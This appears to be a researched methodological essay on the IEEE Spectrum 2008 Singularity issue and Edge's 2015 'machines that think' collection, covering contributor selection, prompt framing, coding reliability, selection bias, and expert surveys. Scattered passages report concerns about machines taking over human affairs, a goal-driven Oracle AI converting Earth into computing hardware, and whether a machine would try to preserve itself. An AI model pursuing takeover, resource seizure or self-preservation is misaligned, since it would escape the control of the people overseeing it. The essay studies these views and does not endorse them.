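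Omohundro argued that if goals are separable from reasoning, anyone who gets hold of a beneficial system can give it a harmful goal and keep all of its ability. He also listed missiles, drones and high-frequency trading among the arms races that would pressure developers to deploy systems too early.

Kate Jeffery, a neuroscientist at University College London, applied that pressure to the rules programmed into machines. In her essay for Edge, she supposed that designers could program a machine never to hurt any human. The machine would then be less effective, and people could exploit it. She thought others would soon find out how to remove the limit to give their machines and themselves an advantage. Like Vinge's 1993 argument about competition, hers assumes that nobody can enforce a common standard. But it doesn't require a machine to resist control, because even a working off switch gives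 no protection if the person who controls it doesn't want to use it.

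## How were the contributors chosen, and how did the questions shape their answers?

To learn from either collection how common a view is among scientists, we would have to know who was invited, by whom, and what they were asked. We don't need to know this to test Jeffery's argument about competition in Edge, or any other contributor's argument. Zorpette and Brockman both left some evidence about the invitations, but neither named anyone who declined.

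### People who impressed the editors

Zorpette wrote in his introduction for IEEE Spectrum that he had asked about six people to contribute, choosing those "who impressed us" with their achievements and publications on the Singularity's main themes. He added that, with a few exceptions, none had publicly embraced or rejected the idea.

Zorpette complained that the debate was seldom a real argument, and preferring people without a record could help, because a writer who has defended a position for ten years will probably defend it again. But the preference also worked against those who knew the arguments best, since people who think hard about a subject usually end up publishing an opinion on it. Yudkowsky wrote no essay for the issue, and neither did Kurzweil, whose claims much of it attacked. Most of the space went to specialists in neighbouring subjects. Koch and Tononi, for instance, introduced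 themselves as two of the few neuroscientists who had spent much of their careers on consciousness. That background made them well qualified to discuss whether a machine could be conscious, but gave them no special authority on whether a machine could design a better machine.

The rule may also have shifted the balance of opinion. Scientists who find the Singularity plausible have more reason to write about it than those who find it silly. If most of the people on record in 2008 were believers, preferring people with no record would have excluded more believers than sceptics. Nobody measured this effect, and it may have been small, since some critics had published too.

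Of the nine people from outside the magazine who wrote feature essays, at least three were exceptions because they had already spoken or written about the Singularity. Vinge had started the modern discussion, Hanson had published on the subject in 1998, and Brooks had given a talk at the Singularity Summit the year before. Without Vinge and Hanson, the issue would have made very little positive case for the Singularity. Horgan was a less obvious exception. His book *The Undiscovered Mind* was about how the mind resists explanation, so the editors had a fair idea of what he would say about copying a mind.

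Zorpette himself asked why a mere journalist should question Kurzweil's conclusion that some people alive today will live indefinitely, and answered, "Because we all know it's wrong." He was talking about immortality, not the whole Singularity. He thought engineers would eventually build a conscious machine and that computers would become "ridiculously powerful", but he rejected the timetable and what he considered a poor grasp of neuroscience, physiology and philosophy. He also noticed that the enthusiasts predicted dates just early enough for them to escape death themselves.

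That is a good reason to look closely at Kurzweil's dates, though someone can badly want something and still be right about when it will arrive. "We all know" doesn't support a claim, so it doesn't help readers who don't already know it.

It is harder to tell how Zorpette's opinion affected the issue. An editor who is sure that nobody alive today will escape death may well be more impressed by a neuroscientist who stresses our ignorance than by an enthusiast who presents a chart. The editors also decided which subjects were central. Nanobots and the neural code, which matter mainly to uploading, each got a full article, but no article was mainly about programs that improve programs.

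His opinion also affected how the magazine presented the essays. Zorpette told readers in advance that Jones, Nordmann and Arnold would explain where the enthusiasts were "myopic". The magazine's advance notice, *The Singularity*, advertised Wallich's chart as a scorecard of "true believers, atheists, and agnostics". The joke is harmless, but it leaves no category for someone who had read Good's argument and thought it was sound.

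Still, Zorpette included his opponents, giving Vinge the last word and Hanson a long essay. He was also willing to meet the enthusiasts in person. The Kurzweil Library's *Intel CTO and Ray Kurzweil Among Visionaries Headlining Singularity Summit 2008* lists Zorpette and Horgan as speakers at that year's summit, along with Kurzweil, Vinge and Yudkowsky.

IEEE Spectrum regularly chose contributors for their eminence. In *The View from the Top*, published for its fortieth anniversary, the magazine asked forty of "technology's masterminds" what was coming next. For its 2017 issue on artificial brains, it questioned "a range of technologists and visionaries". Crowder (2017), writing for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, noted that they included Ruchir Puri, the chief architect of IBM's Watson, and Martine Rothblatt, who founded a movement that promotes transhumanism (the use of technology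 to go beyond human limits). One respondent thought computers might need many hundreds of years to match the brain, and another expected them to do it by 2029. An editor who invites both engineers and transhumanists will probably get a wide range of dates, even if the engineers mostly agree with each other.

### Brockman's circle

Brockman edited and published Edge, and he was also the literary agent of some of the people he invited. One of them was the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who disclosed this in a newspaper article, excerpted by Edge, about the 2015 question. Another contributor, Sheizaf Rafaeli, wrote in his own column that many of the respondents were close friends of Brockman's. He added that he was delighted to be invited and had been told to keep his answer short.

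The agency and the website were closely connected. GrantExec's *Edge Foundation Inc C/O Brockman Inc* lists John Brockman as president of the non-profit behind Edge and gives its address as care of the agency. The writer Evgeny Morozov, also a client of the agency, described the arrangement in 2019 in The New Republic's *Jeffrey Epstein’s Intellectual Enabler* and named Pinker, Dennett and Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, as other clients. All three answered the 2015 question, so with Gopnik at least four contributors were clients at some point. The number is probably higher, but nobody seems to have published it.

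Morozov also said that the agency put no pressure on its authors to take part. He answered the annual questions from 2010 to 2013 and then stopped, because Brockman insisted that answers avoid politics. If Brockman still had that rule in 2015, he did not enforce it strictly. He asked in his own prompt what kind of government an AI would choose for us, and Pentland proposed replacing most of today's bureaucracies.

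Brockman called his regular contributors "Edgies", and wrote in the prompt that many of them had been at the forefront of AI. He traced the conversation back to meetings in 1980 with two "charter members", Isaac Asimov and Pamela McCorduck. The list of 2015 contributors begins with McCorduck and ends with Katinka Matson, Brockman's wife and business partner. Brooks, Russell and Krause had commented on Lanier's *The Myth of AI* for the site shortly before. In 2019 BuzzFeed News found that 80 percent of the more than 900 contributors listed on Edge's website were men.

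Brockman probably favoured scientists who write for general readers over those who publish only technical papers, because an agent needs authors who can explain an idea to the public and whose names sell books. Popular authors often have a thesis to defend, as Bostrom did a few months after *Superintelligence* came out. This doesn't tell us whether the answers leaned towards fear of machines or towards dismissing that fear, since alarming and reassuring books can both sell well.

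Brockman's reasons for inviting particular people in 2015 are not public, but a later project offers some evidence. In 2018, a donor objected to the two women on the guest list for a retreat Brockman was planning in Connecticut. According to Salon's *How Epstein’s influence shaped the exclusion of women in STEM* (2026), which draws on emails released by the US Department of Justice, Brockman replied that the women had been part of a related book about AI, and that no publisher would now buy such a book with essays by 25 men and no women. The choice of contributors to that book therefore depended partly on what publishers would buy, and the same may be true of other books.

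The donor was Jeffrey Epstein, a financier convicted in 2008 of soliciting prostitution from a minor, who died in custody in 2019 while facing federal sex-trafficking charges. BuzzFeed News reviewed the Edge Foundation's tax filings for 2001 to 2017 and found that foundations associated with Epstein gave $638,000 of the almost $857,000 that Edge received in donations, about three-quarters. Their last recorded gift was $30,000 in 2015.

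The same filings show about $1.48 million from book contracts. BuzzFeed News concluded that this would have covered the roughly $1.27 million cost of running the foundation and its website, but not the further $706,000 that Edge spent on travel, conferences and meetings. The answers to the annual questions became books, so on those figures the questions could pay for themselves, but the events needed donors. Epstein is not among the 2015 contributors, and BuzzFeed News did not report that he helped choose them.

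We also don't know how many people turned Brockman down. The astrophysicist Mario Livio, whose article appears in the press file on Edge's website, wrote that Brockman sends his question to about 200 thinkers every year. If that was the figure in 2015, more than nine in ten replied. But Livio was giving a round number for a typical year, and the number who replied ranges from 175 to 192 in the press file. Much of the confusion comes from joint essays, since there were 186 responses but Edge's list names 192 people.

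### Experts on which part?

Most of the Edge collection is not useful for learning what AI researchers thought in 2015. MIRI listed the "argumentative essays" by computer scientists and software engineers and found 32, about 17 percent of the responses.

Even that list includes the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly, the security specialist Schneier, and Sejnowski, who is better known as a neuroscientist. Some of those listed also chose subjects far from the control of intelligent machines. Ursula Martin wondered what sort of thinking machine might help us understand a salt marsh. Brian Christian wrote about the rudeness of asking a stranger for a fact you could look up on a phone. David Gelernter argued that happiness can't be computed, because it is a state of a physical object.

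MIRI disclosed that the list includes three of its advisers (Omohundro, Russell and Tallinn) and one of its researchers (Yudkowsky). Those four wrote an eighth of the essays on the list but about 2 percent of the whole collection, and all four took the danger seriously. A reader who starts from the list will therefore meet that view much more often than one who reads everything, although MIRI chose the essays by the writers' professions rather than their conclusions.

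MIRI also warned against treating computer scientists as the only people qualified to make predictions about AI. It considered psychology and neuroscience highly relevant. It said that mathematics and physics matter because they help set upper limits on cognitive ability, and that economics and sociology matter because they study how people develop and use technology.

This seems right, but it means a contributor can be an expert on one part of the question and an amateur on the next. The physicist Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate, based his answer on Francis Crick's hypothesis that the mind emerges from matter, and concluded that all intelligence is machine intelligence. A physicist is well qualified to discuss what matter can do. The astrophysicist John Mather, also a Nobel laureate, expected artificial intelligence quite soon because investors were putting so much money into it and the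 rewards would be so large. He may have been right, but he was making a forecast about research and investment, which his prize-winning work did not cover.

Psychologists and neuroscientists know most about the abilities that a machine would have to match. Gopnik, who studies how children learn, asked whether machines can learn as well as three-year-olds. Her knowledge is very useful to anyone who expects machines to become intelligent the way humans do, but less useful for judging a machine that designs chips by some other method. Leo Chalupa, a neurobiologist, went beyond his field when he doubted that machines would be capable of abstract thought. Neurobiologists can explain what brains do, but to rule out abstract thought in every machine, Chalupa would need to show that only a brain is capable of it.

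Computer scientists have the best claim on Good's central step, since he was talking about the design of machines. But in 2015 none of them had seen a machine take over the whole job of designing its successor. They knew which methods worked and where those methods failed, and their guesses about what would happen next went well beyond that experience. No profession in either collection had a record of successfully dating such a change. (Economists came closest to having relevant data, and Hanson's figures for past eras left him with dates decades apart.)

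Brockman's list included artists such as Brian Eno and the playwright Richard Foreman, who had no special knowledge of whether machines can improve themselves. But part of the subject is what we should want from such machines, and Russell and Yudkowsky both thought a great deal depended on getting this right. A computer scientist is better than a musician at writing a utility function but probably no better at deciding what should go into it. That is a reason to invite artists, but it is equally a reason to invite nurses and farmers, and the list has very few people like that.

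### What the prompts asked

Spectrum's essayists mostly wrote about their own subjects, while its ten luminaries' answers appeared in boxes with fixed headings. These headings let us compare the answers, but they also put an undefined "Singularity" next to consciousness, which is a different subject. Hofstadter's entries show that respondents could separate the two, but a reader may easily mistake doubts about one for doubts about the other.

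The pairing fits Zorpette's belief that every version of the Singularity centres on a conscious machine. But when he explained early in his introduction how the Singularity would begin, he described Good's series of ever smarter machines and didn't mention consciousness. If the questions in the boxes had followed that description, we would know whether Moore and Pinker thought machines would come to design better machines.

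Brockman's question, "What do you think about machines that think?", was far more open, with no fixed answers, no date and no definition of thinking. Contributors took it to mean "do you expect such machines?", "do you like the idea?", "what counts as thinking?" and other things besides. The geneticist George Church answered that he is himself a thinking machine, made of atoms. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo argued that we shouldn't restrict thinking to what adult humans or present computers do. Samuel Arbesman said his response was less about whether thinking machines were likely than about how society should react if they came, and suggested *naches*, the Yiddish word for parents' pride in their children. These were all fair responses to the question, but we can't tell from them whether the three accepted Good's argument.

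The text around the question was less neutral. Brockman began with superintelligence, which he credited to Bostrom, and said it could pose "existential risks", meaning threats to the survival of humanity. He then cited *Our Final Hour*, a book by the astronomer Martin Rees, and Hawking's warning about the end of the human race. He mentioned *The Myth of AI* further down, but only as evidence that the conversation was continuing. Contributors therefore read three warnings and no sceptical argument before they reached the question. Bostrom and Rees, whose views the prompt had already given, were also on the list of contributors.

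In the next paragraph, Brockman changed direction and asked whether AIs want or expect civil rights, whether they have feelings, what society they would choose for themselves, and whether we and they would include each other in our "circles of empathy". These questions assume that a thinking machine wants something, which Pinker denied. He complained that stories of AI disaster "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence", and suggested that AI might just as well develop along female lines, able to solve problems but with no wish to dominate anyone.

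The prompt may well have encouraged the essays about fear and about feelings, but we can't tell how much. Hawking's warning had been in the newspapers for weeks, so many contributors would have had it in mind anyway, and Shanahan didn't need Brockman to suggest that an AI might suffer. To measure the effect, Brockman would have had to send half of his contributors a different prompt, such as one that began with Brooks's view that AI is a tool and not a threat. He also didn't ask anyone directly whether machines would improve themselves, so if an essay doesn't mention the idea, the contributor may have rejected it, accepted it or never thought about it.

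### Writing without seeing the others

Edge's contributors wrote without seeing one another's responses, as Omohundro mentioned. This was a strength of the method, because nobody could tone down an unpopular opinion to suit the majority or follow a famous colleague who had answered first. When Pinker and Bach both argued that the desire for power comes from evolution and not from intelligence, neither was copying the other's essay.

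Contributors could still have picked up the idea from the same books, and many had known one another's work for years. In his essay, for example, Russell credited Omohundro and Bostrom, who also answered the question, with explaining why badly chosen goals become dangerous in capable machines. All three essays agree on this point, but the three men did not each discover it separately.

Spectrum gave up some of this independence by letting Vinge respond to the other essays. He answered Nordmann's attack on extrapolation in the same issue and accepted part of what Brooks said. Edge's readers have to compare the answers themselves. Schneier and Omohundro, for example, disagreed about whether a machine would try to preserve itself, but neither had a chance to reply to the other. Brockman had used a different format for *The Myth of AI*, in which Lanier spoke first and the others commented. This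 let people disagree directly, but it also let Lanier choose what they disagreed about.

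## Can the answers be sorted and counted?

We can't say how Zorpette's and Brockman's guests compare with other scientists, but we might still be able to count how many guests held each view. Slashdot user jbcarr83 and the blog post *IEEE Spectrum issue on the Singularity* both tried this with Spectrum's report and came to opposite conclusions.

One reason may be that the blogger was using an unusual definition of the singularity, as a future period so changed that nobody can predict what society will be like. Shortages of oil and water could help bring it about. The blogger thought predictions became impractical beyond about 2050, and wondered whether climate projections for 2100 were almost meaningless for the same reason. Someone could agree with all of that and still believe machines will never be as clever as people.

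A reader also has to decide whose opinions to count. Horgan's essay is one sceptical article out of several, but he interviewed many neuroscientists for it. In Andy Ross's copy of the report, *The Singularity*, Eric Kandel of Columbia says no one has "the foggiest notion" how a brain makes a conscious mind, Wolf Singer calls an imminent singularity science fiction, and Steven Rose calls the claims about imminent uploading "pretty much crap". Counting everyone quoted makes the 2008 issue look far more sceptical, and it includes Koch twice, as an author and as one of Horgan's sources.

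Some articles belong on both sides. In the subtitle on its page for Zorpette's introduction, IEEE Spectrum says that converging technologies will change our lives but won't make them indefinitely long, which accepts one version of the Singularity and rejects another.

### Ten people and two questions

The ten luminaries' answers should be the easiest to count, because they are short and all on the same subject. The table below sorts their comments under two questions. It uses the comments in Ross's copy, *The Singularity*, which leaves out the entries that Spectrum printed under fixed headings.

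In this coding, "Singularity" means runaway growth of machine intelligence unless the person gives it another meaning, in which case theirs is used. "Unlikely" counts as a no. "Unclear" covers people who didn't address the question and people who said only what would follow if the thing happened.

| | Runaway growth of machine intelligence? | Machines more intelligent than people? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
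| Hofstadter | Unclear | Unclear | It "might happen someday"; if so, the highest sentient beings will no longer be human |
| Hawkins | No | Yes | Expects machines more intelligent than people, but no runaway |
| Casti | Yes | Yes | Finds the idea sound; a new species will end human supremacy |
| Rodgers | No | Unclear | Doesn't believe in technological singularities |
| Hahn | Unclear | Unclear | Finds machine intelligence an exciting problem, but makes no forecast |
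| Bell | Unclear | Yes | Broadly supports the idea that computers will exceed human problem-solving |
| Pinker | No | Unclear | Sees no reason to believe in a coming Singularity |
| Moore | No | Unclear | Thinks it unlikely, at least for a long time |
| Fruchterman | Unclear | Unclear | Expects a major shift in the rate of technological change |
| Dyson | Unclear | Unclear | Is interested in a singularity that comes from biology |
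| **Total** | **1 yes, 4 no, 5 unclear** | **3 yes, 0 no, 7 unclear** | |

Among the luminaries who took a position, four rejected runaway growth and one accepted it, while three accepted the idea of machines more intelligent than people and none rejected it. Hawkins rejected runaway growth but thought that people could build such machines, and might even do so quickly, so counting him only as a sceptic would leave out his view of machine intelligence.

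The unclear answers make the counts much less certain. If all five people in the first column's "unclear" group privately expected runaway growth, the true count would be six out of ten, and if none of them did, it would be one. The share is therefore between 10 and 60 percent. For machines more intelligent than people, it is between 30 and 100 percent. These ranges cover only the ten people named, who may not resemble other scientists.

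Some of the codes are also debatable. Casti's new species would presumably have to be cleverer than we are, but he didn't say so, and a strict coder would mark him as unclear on intelligence. Moore mentioned machines intellectually more capable than people, but only after an "even if", so he may have expected such machines or may have been granting the point for the sake of argument.

A few answers don't fit the questions. Rodgers expected people to become freer, better educated and smarter, "exponentially so", without any singularity. That is exponential growth in human intelligence, which fits neither column. Fruchterman's shift in the rate of technological change could happen with machines no smarter than those of 2008, and Dyson's biological singularity could happen without machines.

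The post *The Singularity* on the Science Fiction Biology blog reported in May 2008 that only three of the ten respondents, Casti, Hahn and Fruchterman, expected a Singularity within 70 years. Hahn's inclusion is surprising because his comment contains no prediction. The blogger probably took his view from the "Singularity will occur" entry in Hahn's box, which Ross's copy omits. The blogger left out Bell, who said he basically supported the notion.

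If the question is whether any kind of singularity will ever happen, the count rises again, to six out of ten. Bell and Dyson join the blogger's three, as does Hofstadter, whose box reads "Someday in the distant future". We can therefore count one, three or six believers among the same ten people, and we can count Hofstadter himself as a yes (from his box), a no (within 70 years) or unclear (from his comment).

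The essays are no easier to sort. Vinge wrote that the best answer to whether computers will ever be as smart as humans is probably "Yes, but only briefly." The joke suggests an intelligence explosion, but Hawkins could have made it too, because a machine could pass us soon after catching up and improve slowly from then on.

### The "true believer" who gave it less than even odds

Spectrum did some sorting of its own in Wallich's chart, "Who's Who in the Singularity", which used colour to show what people believed. Someone online called the chart the one bright spot in the magazine's coverage, and Bostrom, who was on it, replied that it was bright in a relative sense.

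The chart marked Bostrom in green, meaning a true believer who thinks the Singularity will happen within 30 years. But it also correctly quoted him as giving less than a 50 percent probability to superintelligence by 2033. It listed as his "central argument" the claim that once the Singularity is near, we will all be kicking ourselves for not having brought it about sooner. Bostrom said he didn't endorse that claim.

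The colour and the quotation don't strictly contradict each other. Thirty years from 2008 is 2038, and someone could give superintelligence a 45 percent chance by 2033 and a 55 percent chance by 2038. But someone who thought the chance was 5 percent would also say "less than 50 percent", so the quotation doesn't support the colour.

Calling Bostrom a sceptic would have been no better. Most engineers in 2008 would have thought a 40 percent chance of superintelligence within 25 years extremely high, and it would be a strong reason to prepare. Wallich's few categories could not properly represent a probability like Bostrom's. A chart that gave each person's probability for a fixed event by a fixed date would have avoided this problem, though several people would probably have declined to give a number.

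In the same reply, Bostrom took a position on "Oracle AI" that a coder could record as for, against or undecided, using a sentence of his to justify each. An Oracle AI is a superintelligent machine that people would use only to answer questions. Bostrom agreed that simply giving it the goal of producing the most correct and informative answers was unworkable, because it might convert the whole Earth into computer hardware to calculate better. But he thought it might be much easier to specify constraints that prevent such side effects than to solve the problem of Friendly AI in general. He wasn't sure of this, but he hadn't heard a convincing argument against it.

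He also wanted Hanson and Yudkowsky to keep arguing about the Singularity until they either agreed or at least knew exactly what they disagreed about, and why. They had argued about it many times and always seemed to stop too early. Reaching that point takes much longer than choosing a colour, but other people would learn which facts might settle the question.

Tekla Perry's profile of Kurzweil and Gershenfeld has the same problem to a lesser degree. Perry wrote that both men believed we are on the "event horizon" of a technological singularity. Gershenfeld's own remarks, as *The Singularity* gives them in Ross's version, are about bringing the programmability of the digital world to the physical one. He said that Kurzweil forecast the future, while he himself was investigating technologies that are possible in the present. Someone counting answers would record Gershenfeld as a believer based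 on Perry's sentence, but would probably leave his entry blank based on his own words.

### Would two coders agree?

Researchers who sort free-text answers usually have two people do it separately, and then check how often they agree. The raw percentage can be misleading, because two people who put nearly everything in the same category will agree most of the time whether or not they read carefully. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

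kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means that the coders agreed perfectly, and 0 means that they agreed no more often than they would if each had assigned labels at random in their usual proportions.

If we reduce the table's first column and the Science Fiction Biology count to "yes" and "not yes", we can treat them as two coders' ratings. The ratings match for eight of the ten people, with Casti a "yes" in both and seven others a "not yes" in both. They differ for Hahn and Fruchterman, so the observed agreement is 80 percent.

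In the table, 10 percent of the labels are "yes", compared with 30 percent of the blogger's. If both sets of labels had been assigned at random in those proportions, both would be "yes" 0.1 × 0.3 = 3 percent of the time, and both would be "not yes" 0.9 × 0.7 = 63 percent of the time. That makes 66 percent agreement from chance alone, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66), or about 0.41. A coder who marked all ten people as "not yes" without reading the answers would match the table nine times out of ten, but chance agreement would also be 90 percent, so kappa would be zero.

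Kappa is also very unstable with only ten answers. If the table counted Fruchterman's "major shift" as a yes, kappa would rise from 0.41 to 0.74. The comparison is a bit unfair to the blogger, who was asking about a Singularity within 70 years. Kappa doesn't show whether people disagreed because they read carelessly or because they were asking different questions.

A high kappa doesn't show that the coding is right, either. If both coders read Hawkins's statement that there would be "no singularity" and concluded that he didn't expect machines to surpass us, they would agree but both be wrong. Coders can guard against this by writing definitions of the categories before they start and testing them on awkward answers such as his.

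Edge's 186 essays would be much harder to classify than ten short comments. MIRI listed the essays by computer scientists and software engineers, which mostly required looking up the writers' professions. Sorting essays by opinion requires a judgment about each one, and an essay can easily fit several categories. DeepMind's founders, for example, could be counted as optimists, sceptics or worriers, because they hoped that AI would help to solve urgent global problems, denied that human-level AI was around the corner, and wanted researchers to work on safety.

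Counting words by computer wouldn't solve this. In the same Edge essay, the founders quote Norvig's remark that people used to ask whether it wasn't terrible that AI was a failure, and now ask whether it isn't terrible that AI is a success. They add that the reality is not so extreme. A program that searched for alarming words would find "terrible" twice and might classify the founders as afraid, even though they were playing down the fear.

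Easy essays would also inflate the agreement between coders. Few would dispute that Ursula Martin's piece about a salt marsh makes no forecast about self-improving machines. If many essays are like it, two coders can agree on most of the collection while disagreeing about Dietterich and Poggio, who both mixed reassurance with warnings. A useful study would report kappa separately for the essays that address the question.

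### What selection does to a percentage

Even if coders did all of this perfectly and we knew what every contributor believed, we couldn't say what share of scientists agreed with them, because people with certain views may have been more likely to appear.

An editor's collection can turn a minority view into a majority one, even when every contributor reports their opinion honestly. Suppose 300 of 1,000 scientists hold some view. They are more likely than the others to be included, perhaps because they have written books about it, so the collection has 3 percent of them (9 people) and 1 percent of the other 700 (7 people). The view is then held by 56 percent of the contributors, compared with 30 percent of all the scientists.

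In general, if a share *p* of the population holds the view, and its holders are *r* times as likely to appear as everyone else, the share in the collection will be

*rp* / (*rp* + 1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.3 and *r* = 3, that is 0.9 / 1.6, or 56 percent.

An *r* of 3 can come from smaller biases, because their effects multiply. If people who hold the view are one and a half times as likely to be invited and twice as likely to accept, *r* is already 3. Coding can add to the bias. People who believe in an intelligence explosion are probably more likely to bring it up when the question is as vague as Brockman's, so counting the essays that mention it would overrepresent them further.

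The bias can also go the other way. If Zorpette's preference for people without a public position made believers a third as likely as others to appear, a view held by 30 percent of the population would be held by 12.5 percent of the contributors.

Nobody knows *r* for either collection, so we can't correct for it. We can only see how much the population estimate depends on it. If exactly half of the contributors hold a view, the share in the population is 25 percent when *r* is 3 and 75 percent when *r* is one-third.

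It's tempting to think that 186 responses are enough to overcome this. For a simple random sample of that size, the 95 percent margin of error is at most

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 186),

or about 7 percentage points. But this formula measures only the luck of the draw, and Brockman didn't draw names at random. Someone who applied it to an invited collection with *r* = 3 would report 56 percent, give or take 7, when the true figure was 30. Inviting a hundred times as many people in the same way would cut the margin to less than 1 point and leave the estimate at 56 percent, so the wrong answer would look extremely precise.

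### How later writers used the answers

People tend to drop the context when they cite such collections. Crowder, for example, took two dates, centuries apart, from Spectrum's 2017 questionnaire and attributed them to "one expert" and another without naming either, so readers can't tell whether each date came from an engineer or a transhumanist.

Wikipedia's article *Technological singularity*, in a copy from March 2026, names eight prominent people who dispute the plausibility of a singularity and the intelligence explosion that goes with it:

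- Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft;
- Jeff Hawkins;
- the computer scientist John Holland;
- Jaron Lanier;
- Steven Pinker;
- Theodore Modis, who studies forecasting;
- Gordon Moore;
- the physicist Roger Penrose.

Hawkins, Pinker and Moore share a footnote that cites Spectrum's ten answers of 2008. The article reports their views correctly, since they are three of the four people the table above codes as a no on runaway growth (the fourth is Rodgers). But the sentence makes their doubts look alike, although Hawkins argued for his view and Moore said he didn't know why he held his. A reader who counts eight distinguished doubters may suppose that each had an argument.

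Penrose's idea makes the list even more mixed. He has surmised that an undiscovered quantum theory of gravity lies at the core of consciousness. In a sidebar to the 2008 report, Koch wrote that if this were true, people would need a quantum computer, not an ordinary one, to upload their consciousness, but he saw no compelling evidence for it. Whether or not it is true, the idea is about conscious machines, which Good's argument doesn't need.

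We can't learn how common doubt is from a list of doubters, even an accurate one. The list includes only doubters, so in the formula *r* is infinite and the observed share of doubters is 100 percent, whatever the true share is. Editors could have compiled a list of believers just as easily, starting with Casti from the same ten answers.

The article also mentions, shortly before the doubters, that some scientists, including Hawking, have worried that superintelligence could lead to human extinction. Hofstadter belonged to both groups, since he doubted that a Singularity was near but thought it might wipe people out.

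Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, made a more careful claim when it used *The Myth of AI*, the Edge discussion that Lanier opened in 2014. It treated the discussion as representative of the arguments against worrying about AI, rather than of experts. A collection needs the right proportions of views to represent experts, but to represent arguments it only needs to include the important ones, however many people make each one. If twenty more roboticists had written in to agree with Brooks that people mistake a program's performance for general competence, they would have changed the balance of the discussion a lot without adding a new argument.

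People can also check Open Philanthropy's claim without a survey, by looking for a serious objection that nobody in the discussion raised. A single good one would count against the claim. Dietterich's point that a self-improving machine would have to carry out experiments might qualify, if none of Lanier's commentators made it. A claim about what most experts think can't be checked this quickly, because one more dissenting expert hardly changes a percentage, and even a hundred more would prove little unless we knew how they were chosen.

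## How do the answers compare with systematic surveys of AI researchers?

Researchers were polling one another about intelligent machines long before either symposium. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes several of these polls. In 1972, four decades before Hawking's warning, the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists about the risk that intelligent machines would ultimately take over human affairs. Of those who answered, about half called it negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial.

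In 2006 the organisers of AI@50, an anniversary conference at Dartmouth College, used wireless voting devices to ask the audience for the earliest date at which machines could simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who voted, 41 percent chose "more than 50 years" and another 41 percent chose "never". Moore and Hofstadter, who sounded very sceptical in Spectrum two years later, would have been in the majority.

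### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

In 2012 and 2013, Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller sent a short questionnaire to about 550 people in four groups to find out how opinion was distributed among experts. Two groups had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom helped to organise or host, one on the philosophy and theory of AI and the other on artificial general intelligence. The other two were the members of a Greek association of AI researchers and the 100 most cited living authors in the field.

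The questionnaire avoided the terms "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence" because people associate them with particular camps. It defined a "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent probability of such a machine existing, assuming that science continued without major disruption. They then estimated the probability that a machine would greatly surpass every human in most jobs within 2 years of the first such machine, and within 30 years. They also assigned probabilities totaling 100 percent to five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

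The dates and the chances of superintelligence below are medians. The last column is an average.

| Group | Replies | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by | Superintelligence within 2 years | Within 30 years | Bad or extremely bad for humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 10% | 60% | 35% |
| Artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 15% | 90% | 36% |
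| Greek association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 5% | 55% | 19% |
| Most cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 5% | 50% | 21% |
| **All** | **170 of 549** | **2040** | **10%** | **75%** | **31%** |

People quote the total in the bottom row, but it depends heavily on who replied. People from the conferences on artificial general intelligence made up 20 percent of those invited and 42 percent of those who answered, so they were about 2.9 times as likely to reply as everyone else. The selection formula describes the same distortion for a canvass. Here, though, Müller and Bostrom published each group's figures, so a reader can look at the most cited authors alone. They put the chance of a bad outcome at about one in five, compared with one in three for all respondents.

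The most cited authors agree fairly well with Spectrum's ten luminaries on the speed of the change. The luminaries were much more doubtful about runaway growth than about machines more intelligent than people, and the most cited authors thought superintelligence very unlikely within two years of machines matching people and gave it even odds within thirty. Neither figure is a direct test of Good's argument, because the questionnaire didn't ask how superintelligence would happen. If it came twenty years after machines matched people, human engineers might have done most of the work.

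The survey also shows that whole-brain emulation, one of Spectrum's central ideas, was an unusual choice among leading AI researchers. When respondents ticked the research approaches that might contribute most to high-level machine intelligence, 46 percent of those from the conferences on artificial general intelligence included emulation, but none of the most cited authors did. Hanson's essay relied on emulation entirely, and the magazine's readers had no way of knowing that leading researchers would give it so little weight.

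Edge's optimists and worriers may have disagreed less than their essays suggest. On average, the most cited authors surveyed put the chance of a good outcome at 60 percent, a neutral one at 19 percent, a bad one at 13 percent and an existential catastrophe at 8 percent. Someone with those probabilities could write a 700-word essay saying that things will probably turn out well, or one saying that an 8 percent chance of catastrophe is intolerable.

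Some people refused to take part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at one of the conferences, replied that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided and that "even just formulating such a questionnaire is biased". Müller and Bostrom worried that others had stayed silent for the same reason, so they picked 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them by personal email until three answered. The two from the most cited group expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than their colleagues did. Müller and Bostrom concluded that they had found no support for their worry, but three answers were too few to test it well. People who answer after repeated requests are also probably less hostile to the questions than Dreyfus was.

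### Conference authors in 2016

A year after Brockman's question, Katja Grace of the research organisation AI Impacts led a survey of machine-learning researchers, a more clearly defined population. Her team invited people who had published at the field's two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, regardless of their views about the future. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues report the answers in *Viewpoint*. The response rate was somewhat higher than the 15 percent AI Impacts got in 2023, according to the *FAQ* on its methods.

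Grace also used the term "high-level machine intelligence", but for something much more demanding. AI Impacts' definition requires that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave this a 50 percent chance within 45 years, or by 2061. That is later than the 2050 date from Müller and Bostrom's most cited authors, but the two dates may not conflict, because a machine could do most jobs as well as a typical person long before it could do everything better.

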